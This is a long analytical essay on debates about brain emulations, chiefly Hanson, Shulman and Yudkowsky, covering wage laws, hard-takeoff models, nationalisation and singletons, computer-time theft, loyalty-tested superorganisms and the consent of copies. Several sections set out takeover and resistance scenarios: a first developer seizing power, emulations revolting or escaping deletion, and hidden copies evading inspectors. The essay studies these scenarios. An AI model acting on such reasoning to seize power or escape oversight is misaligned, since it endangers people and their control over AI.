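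This dependence would grow as emulations learned to do every human job. While humans still sell something emulations need, emulations who kill a human lose a supplier or a colleague. After that, humans are tied to emulations mainly as owners to workers or lenders to borrowers, and a borrower may be better off if the lender disappears. Grace writes that, at first glance, a powerful creature gains by taking a human's property once the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human could produce with it. Hanson can answer that retirees also sell nothing and are safe, but then trade no longer protects humans, who must rely on emulations' affection and fear of being the next victims.

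### The exchange of 2006 and 2007

The first long public argument over the 1994 paper was mostly about income. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson objected on a mailing list in March 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, published their emails as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Michael LaTorra, who compiled and introduced the emails, took no side.

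Hughes thought owning shares would not reassure people who already felt that unaccountable elites ran their lives. He wanted a basic income, and he expected that if the public believed Hanson's forecast, it would try to ban uploading. Hanson replied that he had been forecasting, not recommending. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse, then consider what rules might improve it.

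He also asked whom Hughes wanted to help. The copies in a large family would individually be the poorest people alive, yet the family as a whole could be among the richest. Humans would have higher incomes than emulations but need far more to stay alive. Hughes answered that money should go from rich to poor whatever they were made of, but admitted he found it troubling to decide whether a copy family was one rich person or a vast number of poor ones. He suggested a legislature with two houses, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

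Hughes and Hanson's most useful disagreement was about enforcement. Hughes proposed limits on copying, a cap on working hours, and a rule that emulations must spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves. Hanson imagined an emulation called John Smith who needs 10,000 workers. If hardware costs $1 a year per worker and the legal wage is $100 a year, hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Smith could instead run 10,000 hidden copies of himself for $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding them, and none of the copies would complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance.

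Neither man connected the example to peace, but it bears on Hanson's policy. Smith's hidden copies could not sue, open a bank account or call the police without revealing themselves. They would be cut off from shared institutions, the kind of exclusion Hanson had warned about, and a strict wage law might create millions of workers like them.

Two other writers commented, one of them the science fiction novelist David Brin. He scolded both men for not checking that they had understood each other. He defended Hanson's right to describe a harsh world before prescribing remedies, but did not want to leave that world as it was. He expected some emulations to start preying on others even if the humans who owned the computers forbade it, and suggested taxing rapid copying or designing a world in which raising a few children carefully was more rewarding. He was less enthusiastic about giving emulations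 rights, and wrote that he would consider it after "our myriad cyber slaves" had helped to save the Earth and feed every child. By Hanson's reasoning this order is dangerous, because emulations would remain property while they were becoming powerful.

Giulio Prisco, who hoped to be uploaded himself, feared slavery more than poverty. He thought some people would always do terrible things for money, so emulations would need both anti-slavery laws and technical locks like those that protect films from copying, though he expected criminals to break the locks. He also rejected the idea that society would split in two, because he thought future people would move between bodies, merge with one another and add AI parts to their minds. If he is right, the line between human and emulation may blur, which Grace thinks would make humans safer. The journal printed no reply from Hanson to either commentator,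 and nobody in the exchange discussed his point about short and tall people.

### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009 Hanson returned to the question on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and urged readers to prefer law to values when thinking about future robots, a word he used for AIs and computers generally. When he had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want, most said weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. They also said that if he became a robot himself, he should lose all human privileges. The experts at a workshop he had just attended were happy to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for them to have the right values.

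Hanson thought both groups were focusing on the wrong thing. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would want people they already knew and liked, cheap goods, a market for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. They would not look for a country full of sickly, stupid people, or choose one by its answers to an opinion survey. Someone choosing a country to retire in would want the same things, but care less about the market for their skills. Hanson compared the period when robots are roughly as capable as humans to ordinary emigration, and the later period, when robots are vastly more capable, to retirement. By then humans would have little to sell and would mainly need their neighbours to respect their property.

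Grace, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, gives a further reason to prefer law. She argues that outsiders can often tell whether a cleverer mind has kept a simple rule, but rarely what it wants. People already treat companies this way, checking whether staff got their breaks rather than judging the firm's motives. She grants that a machine that truly wanted people to be happy would be better than one that merely traded with them. She adds that law would matter much less if one machine could overpower everyone else.

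Hanson hopes for a comfortable retirement for humans, on the condition that the law protecting them from robots is the same one that protects robots from each other. The same reasoning applies to a retiree who buys a flat abroad. If she holds it under the same property law as local owners, the government has to weaken the law protecting their homes in order to take hers, so they have reason to object. If foreigners hold flats under a special permit instead, the government can cancel the permits overnight without making any local owner less secure.

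A separate law for humans would be like the permit, because emulations could repeal it without weakening any rule that protects them from one another. They would then have little reason to fear being next, and Hanson's argument would fail at its second step. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to Chalmers, Hanson therefore made it a priority to minimise the ways institutions formally treat "us" and "them" differently. His 1994 fallback, a tax on emulations and copying, is such a difference, even if it is safer than a ban.

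Emulations and humans could also stop sharing a legal system without anyone planning it. Fast emulations would find human courts so slow that they would want faster ones of their own. If they moved their legal business there, the old courts might end up handling little except human property, and emulations would lose almost nothing by closing them.

A law could also ruin humans without naming them. Cancelling all debts would formally treat everyone alike, but if nearly all lenders were human and nearly all borrowers were emulations, it would transfer a large part of human wealth to emulations in a day. Emulations would have a selfish reason to resist only if many of them were lenders too. Letting emulations lend and own property, as Hanson advises, would therefore protect humans as well, but only if enough emulations earn more than their hardware costs and have something to save.

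## Whether the first developer would seize power, 2008 to 2014

Hanson's argument that fear of being next keeps the peace holds only if there are many parties of roughly similar strength. In November 2008 he argued that emulations would arrive in such a world, during a debate on his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the dangers of advanced AI. They debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one project took over the world, a possibility nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, including guest posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman, and many of the comments. Part of the debate concerned emulations, which Hanson said he understood better than other forms of AI.

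### How Hanson expected the market to behave

In *Emulations Go Foom*, his post of 22 November, Hanson wrote that exclusive rights to an emulation that cost less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. But he thought nobody could raise a trillion dollars from investors for a project with a 1 percent chance of success, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative.

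News of the first successful emulation would bring the developer's rivals enormous investment. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would catch up quickly and the leader could hardly be more than a year ahead. The leader would spend that time trying one shortcut after another to make its emulation cheaper, checking each time that the mind stayed sane. Hanson expected the first few tenfold savings to come easily and later ones to be hard to find.

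Some project would start selling its emulations once they cost much less than human workers in a profession whose members it could scan. Selling would risk leaks, but the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product, giving rivals more time. The first group to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell, and the first seller might lose to a group with cheaper emulations. The winner's shareholders might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain once did. Hanson thought self-interest would still discourage the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had.

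Hanson's forecast depends on how easily knowledge spreads. He thought humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not pick up human innovations, while early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could imitate them. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse and video conferencing to an audience in 1968. Engelbart saw early that people could use computers to build better computing tools, but he lost most of his funding within a few years and his team never gained a dominant position.

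Hanson saw no special reason for war in any of this. He expected emulation, like most new technology, to displace competitors by lowering costs, and firms and countries to adopt it because it was profitable. "This is nothing like nukes, which are only good for war," he wrote. The comparison with other cost-saving technology is weakest on recruitment. A firm with cheap emulations could copy people it already trusted, while a firm with a cheaper way to make steel would still have to hire engineers, managers and guards, who might refuse to help it seize power.

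### Shulman's model of a hard takeoff

Shulman answered the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. A hard takeoff is a jump in ability so fast that nobody else has time to react. Shulman imagined a project whose few thousand human researchers have produced a working emulation. Once an emulation costs less to run than a researcher's salary, the project can expand more cheaply by copying its engineers than by hiring. An emulated engineer can study at high speed and then be copied, so further progress is limited by hardware rather than people.

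Let $s$ be the project's stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving the design. Let $h$ be its hardware and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s).$$

Shulman treated $h$ as fixed in the short run. He noted that growth doubles steadily only if $e$ depends on $s$ in one particular way. If $e$ is proportional to $s$, so that $e = ks$ for some constant $k$, then

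$$s(t) = s_0 \exp(hkt), \qquad T_{\text{double}} = \frac{\ln 2}{hk},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting stock. Hardware is in the denominator of the doubling time, so ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth.

If $e$ rises more slowly than $s$, for example as its square root, progress continues but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. If $e$ rises faster, for example as the square of $s$, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The equation then gives infinite knowledge within a finite time, though some physical limit would stop the growth first. The table uses invented figures for a project that starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 10,000 emulated researchers at human speed.

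| How $e$ rises with $s$ | First three doublings of knowledge, in months | The same with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| As the square root | 10, 14, 20 | 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 |
| In proportion | 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 |
| As the square | 6, 3, 1.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 |

More hardware makes progress ten times faster in every row, but never turns slowing progress into accelerating progress. Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase could bring an "immediate explosion" of better software. He may be right about the pace, but he offered no evidence about how $e$ depends on $s$, and that relationship determines whether the rapid progress would last.

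A short burst of efficiency gains might be enough for the first developer to seize power. Hanson himself expected several easy tenfold gains, and three of them would make emulations a thousand times more efficient, which is about ten doublings. In the proportional case, ten doublings take almost seven years on the original hardware and a little over eight months on ten times as much. With enough hardware, a project one year ahead could use up the easy gains before its nearest rival had a working emulation.

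Running emulations faster would also give the first developer more working time before rivals caught up. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. At a thousandfold speed-up, four years would give emulated researchers four thousand years of working time. Salamon thought this could be a benefit because the leader could spend the time on safety, but she also warned that a single copy family might use the time to take over, through economic power or by hacking.

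The project would need computers to run all these copies. A government could give it a large part of the country's server farms. A private firm could raise money by selling computer games, music and books online without saying who had made them. Shulman also imagined the project persuading, bribing or blackmailing a few dozen billionaires and executives who controlled server farms.

### Opportunity cost, secret designs and borrowed money

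Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". He wrote that being good at making emulations does not make a firm good at making cheaper ones, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get the cheapest researchers. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by using a thing one way instead of another.

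Suppose an emulated engineer costs $5,000 a year to run and would rent for $100,000. A firm that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up that rent, so the research costs it as much as it would cost a rival who rents the same engineer. Hanson added that if firms gained by buying from themselves, they would join together in large cooperatives. But conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

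This reasoning holds only if rivals can rent the emulated engineers. Shulman replied that at first only the leader would know how to make a cost-effective emulation, so it would get much more research for its money than anyone else. Even a firm that cared only about profit would keep the design to itself for a while, because selling it would end its monopoly. The leader could not rent out a million engineers at $100,000 each without driving the price down, so it would forgo much less than that on most of the engineers it kept for itself. Opportunity cost still matters, because every month of secrecy costs the leader revenue and gives a rival a chance to sell first.

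Miller then asked whether the leader would have any advantage in raising money. He imagined a second firm that needs a lot of time and capital to develop a cheap design, and argued that it could borrow as much as it wants if investors expect it to be profitable in the long run. Miller was right that the firm could raise the money, but borrowing wouldn't give it more time. A few months may be decisive if the leader's researchers are thinking a thousand times faster.

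Shulman answered that investors lend only if they expect courts to enforce the debt and governments to leave the firm alone. A firm that borrowed to pay for a hard takeoff could then ignore the courts, and its lenders would have to rely on its honour. Hanson's human rentiers would be in the same position.

Hanson complained that each of his replies drew a much longer one, and invited Shulman to summarise his main argument so that he could respond. In the published exchange he did not answer the point about sole knowledge of the design. A week later, in *Total Tech Wars*, he accepted part of it. He wrote that if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already very cheap, the group could gain enormous wealth and use it as it liked.

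### Nationalisation, races and treaties

Shulman doubted that governments would let Hanson's market begin. In comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, he argued that any American or Chinese president who understood what was coming would nationalise the firm, because emulations would push wages below what humans can live on and upset the military balance. Emulations would also become the majority, so democracies would have to deny them the vote or hand them power.

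He described how a state might instead scan a few skilled and loyal people and test their copies exhaustively, destroying some in the process. The copies would run military robots, watch the population and research better emulations. Restarting them regularly from saved versions would keep their loyalties from drifting. Eventually they would control the whole planet and form what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can overturn.

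Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so copies chosen for their sanity and earning power would not stay united enough. Shulman later developed his answer in a paper on superorganisms. Neither man discussed a drawback of Shulman's restarts. A researcher restored from an old save forgets everything learned since, so a government that wanted rapid research would have to trust its copies for long periods between restarts.

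Hanson then said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller said that he did. Shulman said that rulers usually have selfish reasons to treat outsiders tolerably, because they can trade with them or tax them, but that those reasons disappear when people's labour is worth less than the cost of keeping them alive. He expected most victors to disarm everyone else and to kill only where necessary to stop a rival. He also said that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority, and that human rentiers would be such a minority.

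A reply on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson's, noted that governments let electronic technology develop largely unregulated, and asked why emulations would be different. Shulman had already listed reasons, including the military balance and permanent unemployment, and nobody explained why a government that took them seriously would not intervene.

Miller thought governments would have plenty of warning. In *Billion Dollar Bots*, he imagined a group with $300 million renting perhaps $3 billion worth of computer hardware for a thousand off-peak hours. Its first emulation might think at a tenth of human speed. It would be commercially useless, but everyone would see that cheap ones were coming, and governments might spend trillions to get them first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly, yet each could gain by racing whatever the other did. A visible early emulation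 therefore makes an arms race more likely, even though it reduces the chance of a secret takeover.

Hanson thought that predicting such a war could help cause it. If each side believes the other is fighting for total victory, both will find it too risky to cooperate. Governments had also wasted a lot of money on technological races they imagined they had to win. Yudkowsky replied by describing three possible worlds. In the first, progress is so gradual that nobody can pull far ahead, even in secret. In the second, a secretive leader can pull away, but sharing technology prevents it. In the third, one discovery lets its owner take over even if everyone shared technology until the day before. Expectations decide the outcome only in the second world, so Hanson's warning is strongest there. Neither Hanson nor Shulman showed which of these worlds emulations would bring.

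Shulman thought peace was possible, but only through treaties backed by inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives. He preferred treaties but did not say how inspection would work. Inspectors would face the problem of hidden copies that Hanson had raised against Hughes.

### Computer security and the last missing piece

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg examined what would make the outcome more or less violent. Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Sandberg had co-written the emulation roadmap. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which research advances and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

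An emulation needs fast hardware, detailed scans and enough neuroscience to turn the scans into a working model. If hardware is the last to arrive, the first emulations will be slow, expensive and few, and their numbers will grow as computers improve. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. Suppose an emulation costs $1 million a year to run when the scans and neuroscience are ready, and the cost of computing halves every two years. A project with $1 billion a year could run a thousand emulations. If the neuroscience took twenty years longer, the same budget would pay for about a million from the start.

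Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2010), had already warned of this build-up of spare computing power, known as a hardware overhang. Salamon thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, because hardware is hard to influence and engineers can automate imaging. If she is right, we should expect the sudden version.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before anyone fully understands them, because more emulations could then start at the same time. If laboratories had scanned ten thousand people by the time the models worked, many copy families could appear together. If scanning came last, copies of the first person scanned might fill the available computers. A delay in neuroscience would thus make the change more sudden but perhaps less concentrated, though much would depend on who owned the scans.

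Security matters because a thief who breaks into a data centre could use its computers to run more copies of an emulation, which could then help with the next break-in. In Shulman's equation, the theft increases $h$. Eckersley described part of this mechanism in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A billionaire who leads badly will usually build a poor organisation, but an emulation with a thousand times more resources could run a thousand times more copies that share its goal. Groups of emulations that feared one another might therefore attack first. Eckersley and Sandberg judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but likely to destabilise world politics if computer time is easy to steal.

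The case for open research also depends on whether computers are secure. If they are, publishing the methods lets many groups run emulations on their own machines and shortens the leader's advantage. Otherwise, it lets thieves run emulated workers on stolen machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively expected that good security was possible and favoured open science and open-source software. Yudkowsky had noted in 2008 that a developer who published everything would still have to trust that no partner was hiding a trick for running emulations ten times faster.

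### Why peace through trade needs more than one power

Yudkowsky assigned an "unfriendly" AI with a decisive lead a payoff of 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly", and that if it meant an AI that saw itself in a total war, the AI would of course fight instead of trading. But a selfish agent that did not see itself in a war would still have reason to seize what it wanted if it were strong enough to gain more that way than by trading.

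The earlier calculation about joining an attack shows what changes. There, $p$ is the chance that an attacker later loses everything to someone else, and $c$ is the cost of attacking as a share of its wealth. A developer that has disarmed everyone can treat $p$ as zero. If everyone else owns a share $h$ of all wealth (not hardware, in this formula), seizing it pays whenever

$$c < \frac{h}{1-h}.$$

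If others own half of all wealth, the developer gains by seizing it unless it loses everything it already had in the attack. It has no reason to fear being attacked next, because nobody is left to attack it, and courts can restrain it only if it chooses to obey them. Only the developer's own values then protect humans. Yudkowsky thought the right values might be enough, and preferred a benevolent singleton to endless competition. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but feared that creating one might require a war.

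In Hanson's scenario, humans stay rich as owners. Shulman thought this would require emulations obedient enough to keep paying the humans, and that someone could use such obedient emulations to conquer the world. Hanson could answer that emulations would pay because of law and mutual dependence, even if they were not especially obedient. That answer requires that several independent powers already exist when the first emulations start work, and that each can resist a developer that stops obeying the law.

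## Contracts or shared values among copies, 2008 to 2011

The day after his exchange with Hanson about takeoffs, Shulman considered the future Hanson preferred, in which many firms compete and no developer seizes power. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* (2008), he argued that humans could lose their property even in that future, because most emulated workers would expect to die soon.

In that market, a slightly better worker completely displaces a slightly worse one. Suppose a machine rents for $6,000 a year and the emulated programmer on it earns exactly that. An investor then trains another emulation to do 5 percent more work in the same time. Copies of the new emulation can pay up to $6,300 for the machine, and once rents reach that level, every copy of the older programmer is $300 short. Shulman expected repeated waves of such replacements. Emulations on subsistence wages could not spare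 thousands of hours to retrain, so investors would train one, copy it, and replace all the workers who lacked the training. In the comments on the original blog post, *"Evicting" brain emulations*, he agreed that specialisation would leave room for many kinds of worker, but said it would not protect the workers in any one trade from replacement.

Shulman imagined a Google server farm housing millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language takes over, and copies of Bob, who knows it, offer to do the work more cheaply. The Alices know Google will soon evict them. They might accept this or use politics and violence to take capital from its owners. Many other emulations would expect the same fate and have reason to join them, and emulations might also make up the army. Shulman therefore thought humans could stay rich only if emulations were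 obedient enough to die on schedule, which would also make them obedient enough to conquer the world for someone.

### Why Hanson expected few revolts

Hanson answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He wrote that people with ordinary personalities in poor societies had accepted starvation, mass slavery, the killing of old people who could no longer work, and even genocide. Most of those societies were not totalitarian. He thought wealth allowed people to find such deaths intolerable, and that emulations would be too poor to do so.

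This history shows that societies can survive such deaths, but not that the victims agreed to them. Many victims were too weak to resist, whereas emulations would probably do most of the policing and soldiering. The examples should also worry human rentiers, because a society used to ending the lives of workers who no longer pay their way might not spare humans who do no work at all.

Hanson also listed ways to prevent revolts without slavery. Lenders could install devices to locate and disable hardware when repossession is due. They could bring in better workers gradually, and avoid using neighbouring machines to house copies that will become obsolete at the same time, which would make a revolt harder to coordinate. They could train each copy family for several trades, so that the family survives when one trade disappears. They could also choose emulations that had never rebelled, even in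 simulated tests, and let other copies of the same person own the hardware and switch it off.

Shulman agreed that such methods might work, but thought they supported his point. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to control the world. Hanson gave no probability but replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither practice comes close to creating a world dictatorship. Hanson seems right about most of the methods he listed, since scattering workers across many machines makes it harder for them to act together and gives nobody a loyal army. The disabling devices are more dangerous, because a single organisation that controlled them on most of the world's hardware could shut down anyone who opposed it.

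Hanson allowed that lenders might have to guarantee retirement, perhaps as endless life at slow speed in a cheap virtual world. He expected societies that avoided this expense and still had few revolts to outcompete the others. But the expense might be tiny for workers like the Alices. If running costs fall in proportion to speed, a retiree at a thousandth of normal speed costs $6 a year instead of $6,000, and $60 invested at 10 percent would pay for that indefinitely. Retirement would also help humans, because it would create a large class of emulations who live off property. Workers who expected to join that class would have a selfish reason to protect rentiers, which was missing from Hanson's first argument, about short people and tall people.

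### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman then considered workers who would not mind being replaced. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argued that groups of related, self-sacrificing emulations, which he called superorganisms, would do much more work per machine than selfish emulations, so competition would favour superorganisms.

One advantage is that owners could run workers only at their best. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction, and they produce nothing while asleep. An owner could save an emulation's state at a moment of peak productivity, start a copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy when it finished. If a task required background knowledge, the owner could have one copy learn it, save that copy, and start later copies from the new save.

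Suppose, using invented figures, that an ordinary emulated programmer sleeps for eight hours a day, rests for eight, and works for eight at an average of 60 percent of its best. Its machine yields 4.8 hours of peak-quality work a day. If the owner instead starts a fresh copy every hour, and each copy reads its instructions for six minutes and works at its best for the other 54, the machine yields 21.6 hours. That is 4.5 times as much, mainly because the machine no longer spends time on sleep and leisure. This is consistent with Shulman's estimate that the method could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If competition lowered the price of programming by the same factor, an ordinary programmer would earn about 22 percent of the rent on its machine.

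The owner would delete 24 copies a day on each machine. Slow retirement becomes expensive when careers are this short. Even at a thousandth of normal speed, the copies that one machine retired in a year would need almost nine machines. Getting the full gain would therefore require workers who accept deletion.

Superorganisms could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, build the next generation from the best, and delete the rest. They could alter the emulation software to mimic drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most such changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Methods that worked only on one person's brain would give that person's copy family a lead that grew with each round.

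Choosing the best from a larger group of copies would bring diminishing gains. If training results followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the best of a thousand copies would be about 32 percent above average, and the best of a million about 49 percent. Some of that lead would come from luck on the day of the test.

The same methods could produce the loyal copies that Shulman had described in 2008, which were tested and regularly restarted. He now added that testers could put copies in staged situations and examine their software directly, and that members would agree to be deleted before their values drifted.

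Finally, a superorganism could limit its own numbers without help from patent law, because members who cared only about the group would not be tempted to make extra copies for their own gain. Suppose a thousand copies with a rare skill each earn $20,000 a year on machines that rent for $6,000. Together they have $14 million a year to spend on further experiments. A selfish member could make one more copy and keep most of the $14,000 that the new copy earned above its rent. If every member did so, pay would fall to $6,000 and the surplus would disappear. Courts could punish unlicensed copying, but Shulman thought the temptation would be greater than with any software today because labour is such a large part of business costs.

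Shulman thought some living people already had suitable attitudes. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the person dies. Shulman acknowledged that the question concerned a person's successor, not two copies living at once. Other people might sacrifice themselves for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if another copy could carry on their projects. Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would want her copies to care about one another, because a quarrel between them would harm people she cared about.

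### War, inspection and a single world power

Shulman expected countries that banned superorganisms to fall behind, and feared that countries full of them would be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a surprise attack but certain to lose 90 percent of its inhabitants to retaliation. Selfish attackers would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could use the spoils to build hardware for new copies and would regard the loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

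The two societies differ less if selfish emulations keep backups in safe places, because those that regard a restart as survival might take the same gamble. Shulman assumes in the example that there is no third power, but one could deter either kind of attacker. If an attacker captures all the wealth of an equal rival but loses 90 percent of its own original wealth, it ends up with 1.1 times what it started with. The attack then raises its expected wealth only if the chance that someone else destroys it afterward is below about 9 percent.

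In 2008 Shulman wanted treaties but didn't say how inspection would work, and in his 2010 paper he proposed a method. Each country in a treaty would contribute copies from its own trusted family to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside software whose code everyone could read, see the same evidence, and send out only short public messages. After each inspection, the operators would reset the inspectors to a saved state so they could not carry secrets home. This would help detect the hidden workers Hanson had described to Hughes, because an inspector could search a private computer and then forget everything except whether it had found a violation.

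Larger coalitions of this kind could grow into a singleton. Copies of one loyal save could observe every resident. Shulman said that such a government could ban weapons of mass destruction and defend a liberal constitution, or it could impose a permanent tyranny. He also thought a singleton could be desirable because it could limit competition. Without any limit, families might have to adopt every risky change that raised output, until nothing that humans value was left in them. He therefore suggested selecting and testing the first emulations for benevolence, in the hope that later groups would inherit it.

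### Hanson's reply

Hanson responded in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, first objecting that larger systems tend to share values less closely. Values agree closely within a single brain, less within a family and even less within a species, and teams and firms are more united than nations. As the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may drift apart. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources, and even groups that share values perfectly can coordinate badly.

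In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a reader objected that the parts of a future system would communicate constantly and so would not evolve independently. Hanson answered that he meant only that nobody could predict one part perfectly from the others. The reader called this a demanding standard and noted that a large group can stay united despite a few rebels. Hanson's historical pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks, because families and nations have never been able to restore their members' earlier opinions.

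His second objection is that frequent resets would lose specialist skills. Copies that work in different trades learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A save that is good on average may be much worse at each trade than a specialist. Shulman's group could keep a separate save for every trade, but the specialists would need years of different experience, and their values could diverge during those years. Frequent resets would lose little skill on an hour-long coding task, but much more in running a company.

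Hanson also doubted that testing could make people more loyal without drawbacks. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. He accepted that copies with the same intensive training would coordinate a little better, but saw no reason for this advantage to extend to a whole civilisation.

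Hanson's main alternative to a superorganism was property, contract and trade. Farmers who could not get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, without any shared devotion to a group. Emulations could go further by agreeing to the terms of a life before it began. The original would consider what resources the copy would start with and accept that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay. The copy would wake up remembering that it had just agreed. Hanson thought this required some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would.

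Emulations would need property law even if every family were perfectly united, because families might rob or enslave one another. Hanson argued that once this law existed, extending it to dealings within a family would take little extra effort. This is a good reason to expect contracts to provide much of the economic gain Shulman described. The argument applies less to war, because no court has authority over both powers.

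### Whether the original's consent binds the copy

A copy starts with the memories and values of the person who agreed to be copied, so this consent is stronger than any a human child gives. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that courts already hold people responsible for what their earlier selves did. They suggest closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way.

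Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* shows how the agreement could go wrong. Someone half listens to a company's explanation of temporary copies, goes to sleep, and wakes up as the copy, with half a report to write and a day to live. The copy protests that it never wanted to be the copy, and the original replies, "We signed up for this!" If the copy still objects, it may finish the work and retire to a slower community, or it may stay at full speed on the condition that neither version ever makes a temporary copy again. This condition is a sensible safeguard because it penalizes the original for agreeing carelessly.

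The original's judgement is most reliable for short-lived copies. A person can predict fairly well how they will feel after an hour of work, but they know much less about how a copy will feel after ten years, when it has friends and projects the original never had. Hanson needs the agreement to work for the Alices, whose consent is years old and whose eviction date depends on a market nobody could foresee.

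In comments on his 2008 post, Hanson argued that possible people, if they could join a deal, would choose a chance of a short life over no life. Shulman objected that people who do not yet exist cannot bargain, and recalled that Hanson himself had described deal-making as favouring living people with power. Even if Hanson is right about what possible people would choose, a copy that is glad to have lived can still want to go on living, so the agreement does not remove its reason to resist when its life is due to end.

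An owner could also manufacture consent. If a copy refused its terms, the owner could restore the save and try a different speech, a better mood or a smaller fee until some version said yes. After a thousand attempts, that yes would be very weak evidence of what the person wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests giving digital people a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would mean forbidding anyone to reload copies that had objected. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it is able to consent. But they warn that consent is not always enough, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

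Shulman's loyalty tests raise a similar problem. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making minds safe can wrong them, for example through systematic deception or wrongful destruction. The tests rely on deception, since a staged situation works only if the copy believes it is real, and the testers delete copies that fail. Committed members of a superorganism might accept this in advance, but the first tests would happen before anyone knew which copies were committed.

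### Who would enforce the ending

The owner of the hardware could switch an emulation off if the emulations guarding the building cooperated. Otherwise, the owner would have to rely on the police, who might be emulations with similar contracts. A copy near its end also has little to fear from punishment, since it is about to lose everything.

The short story *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015) imagines enforcement through reputation. Its hero, an uploaded man, publishes standing terms for anyone who runs a copy of him. Whoever runs a copy must not torture it, must let it contact outsiders, and must either give it a reasonable chance to pay off the debt for its creation or free it. Each copy keeps its side of the deal partly because whoever runs it could delete it, and partly because a long record of kept promises encourages people to run more copies.

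A simple condition shows when reputation would be enough. Let $q$ be the chance that a copy could escape its ending, and $L$ the value to it of the life it would gain. Let $D$ be the damage that its broken promise would do to the rest of its family, and $\delta$ the weight it gives to that damage compared with its own interests. The copy keeps its promise if

$$\delta D \ge qL.$$

Suppose a copy has an even chance of escape, and its escape would deprive the family of 10,000 future lives, each worth as much as its own. It keeps its promise if it gives each relative's life at least 1/20,000 of the weight it gives its own. This supports Hanson's claim that contracts require far less loyalty than a superorganism does. But a completely selfish copy, with $\delta = 0$, would resist whenever it had any chance of escaping.

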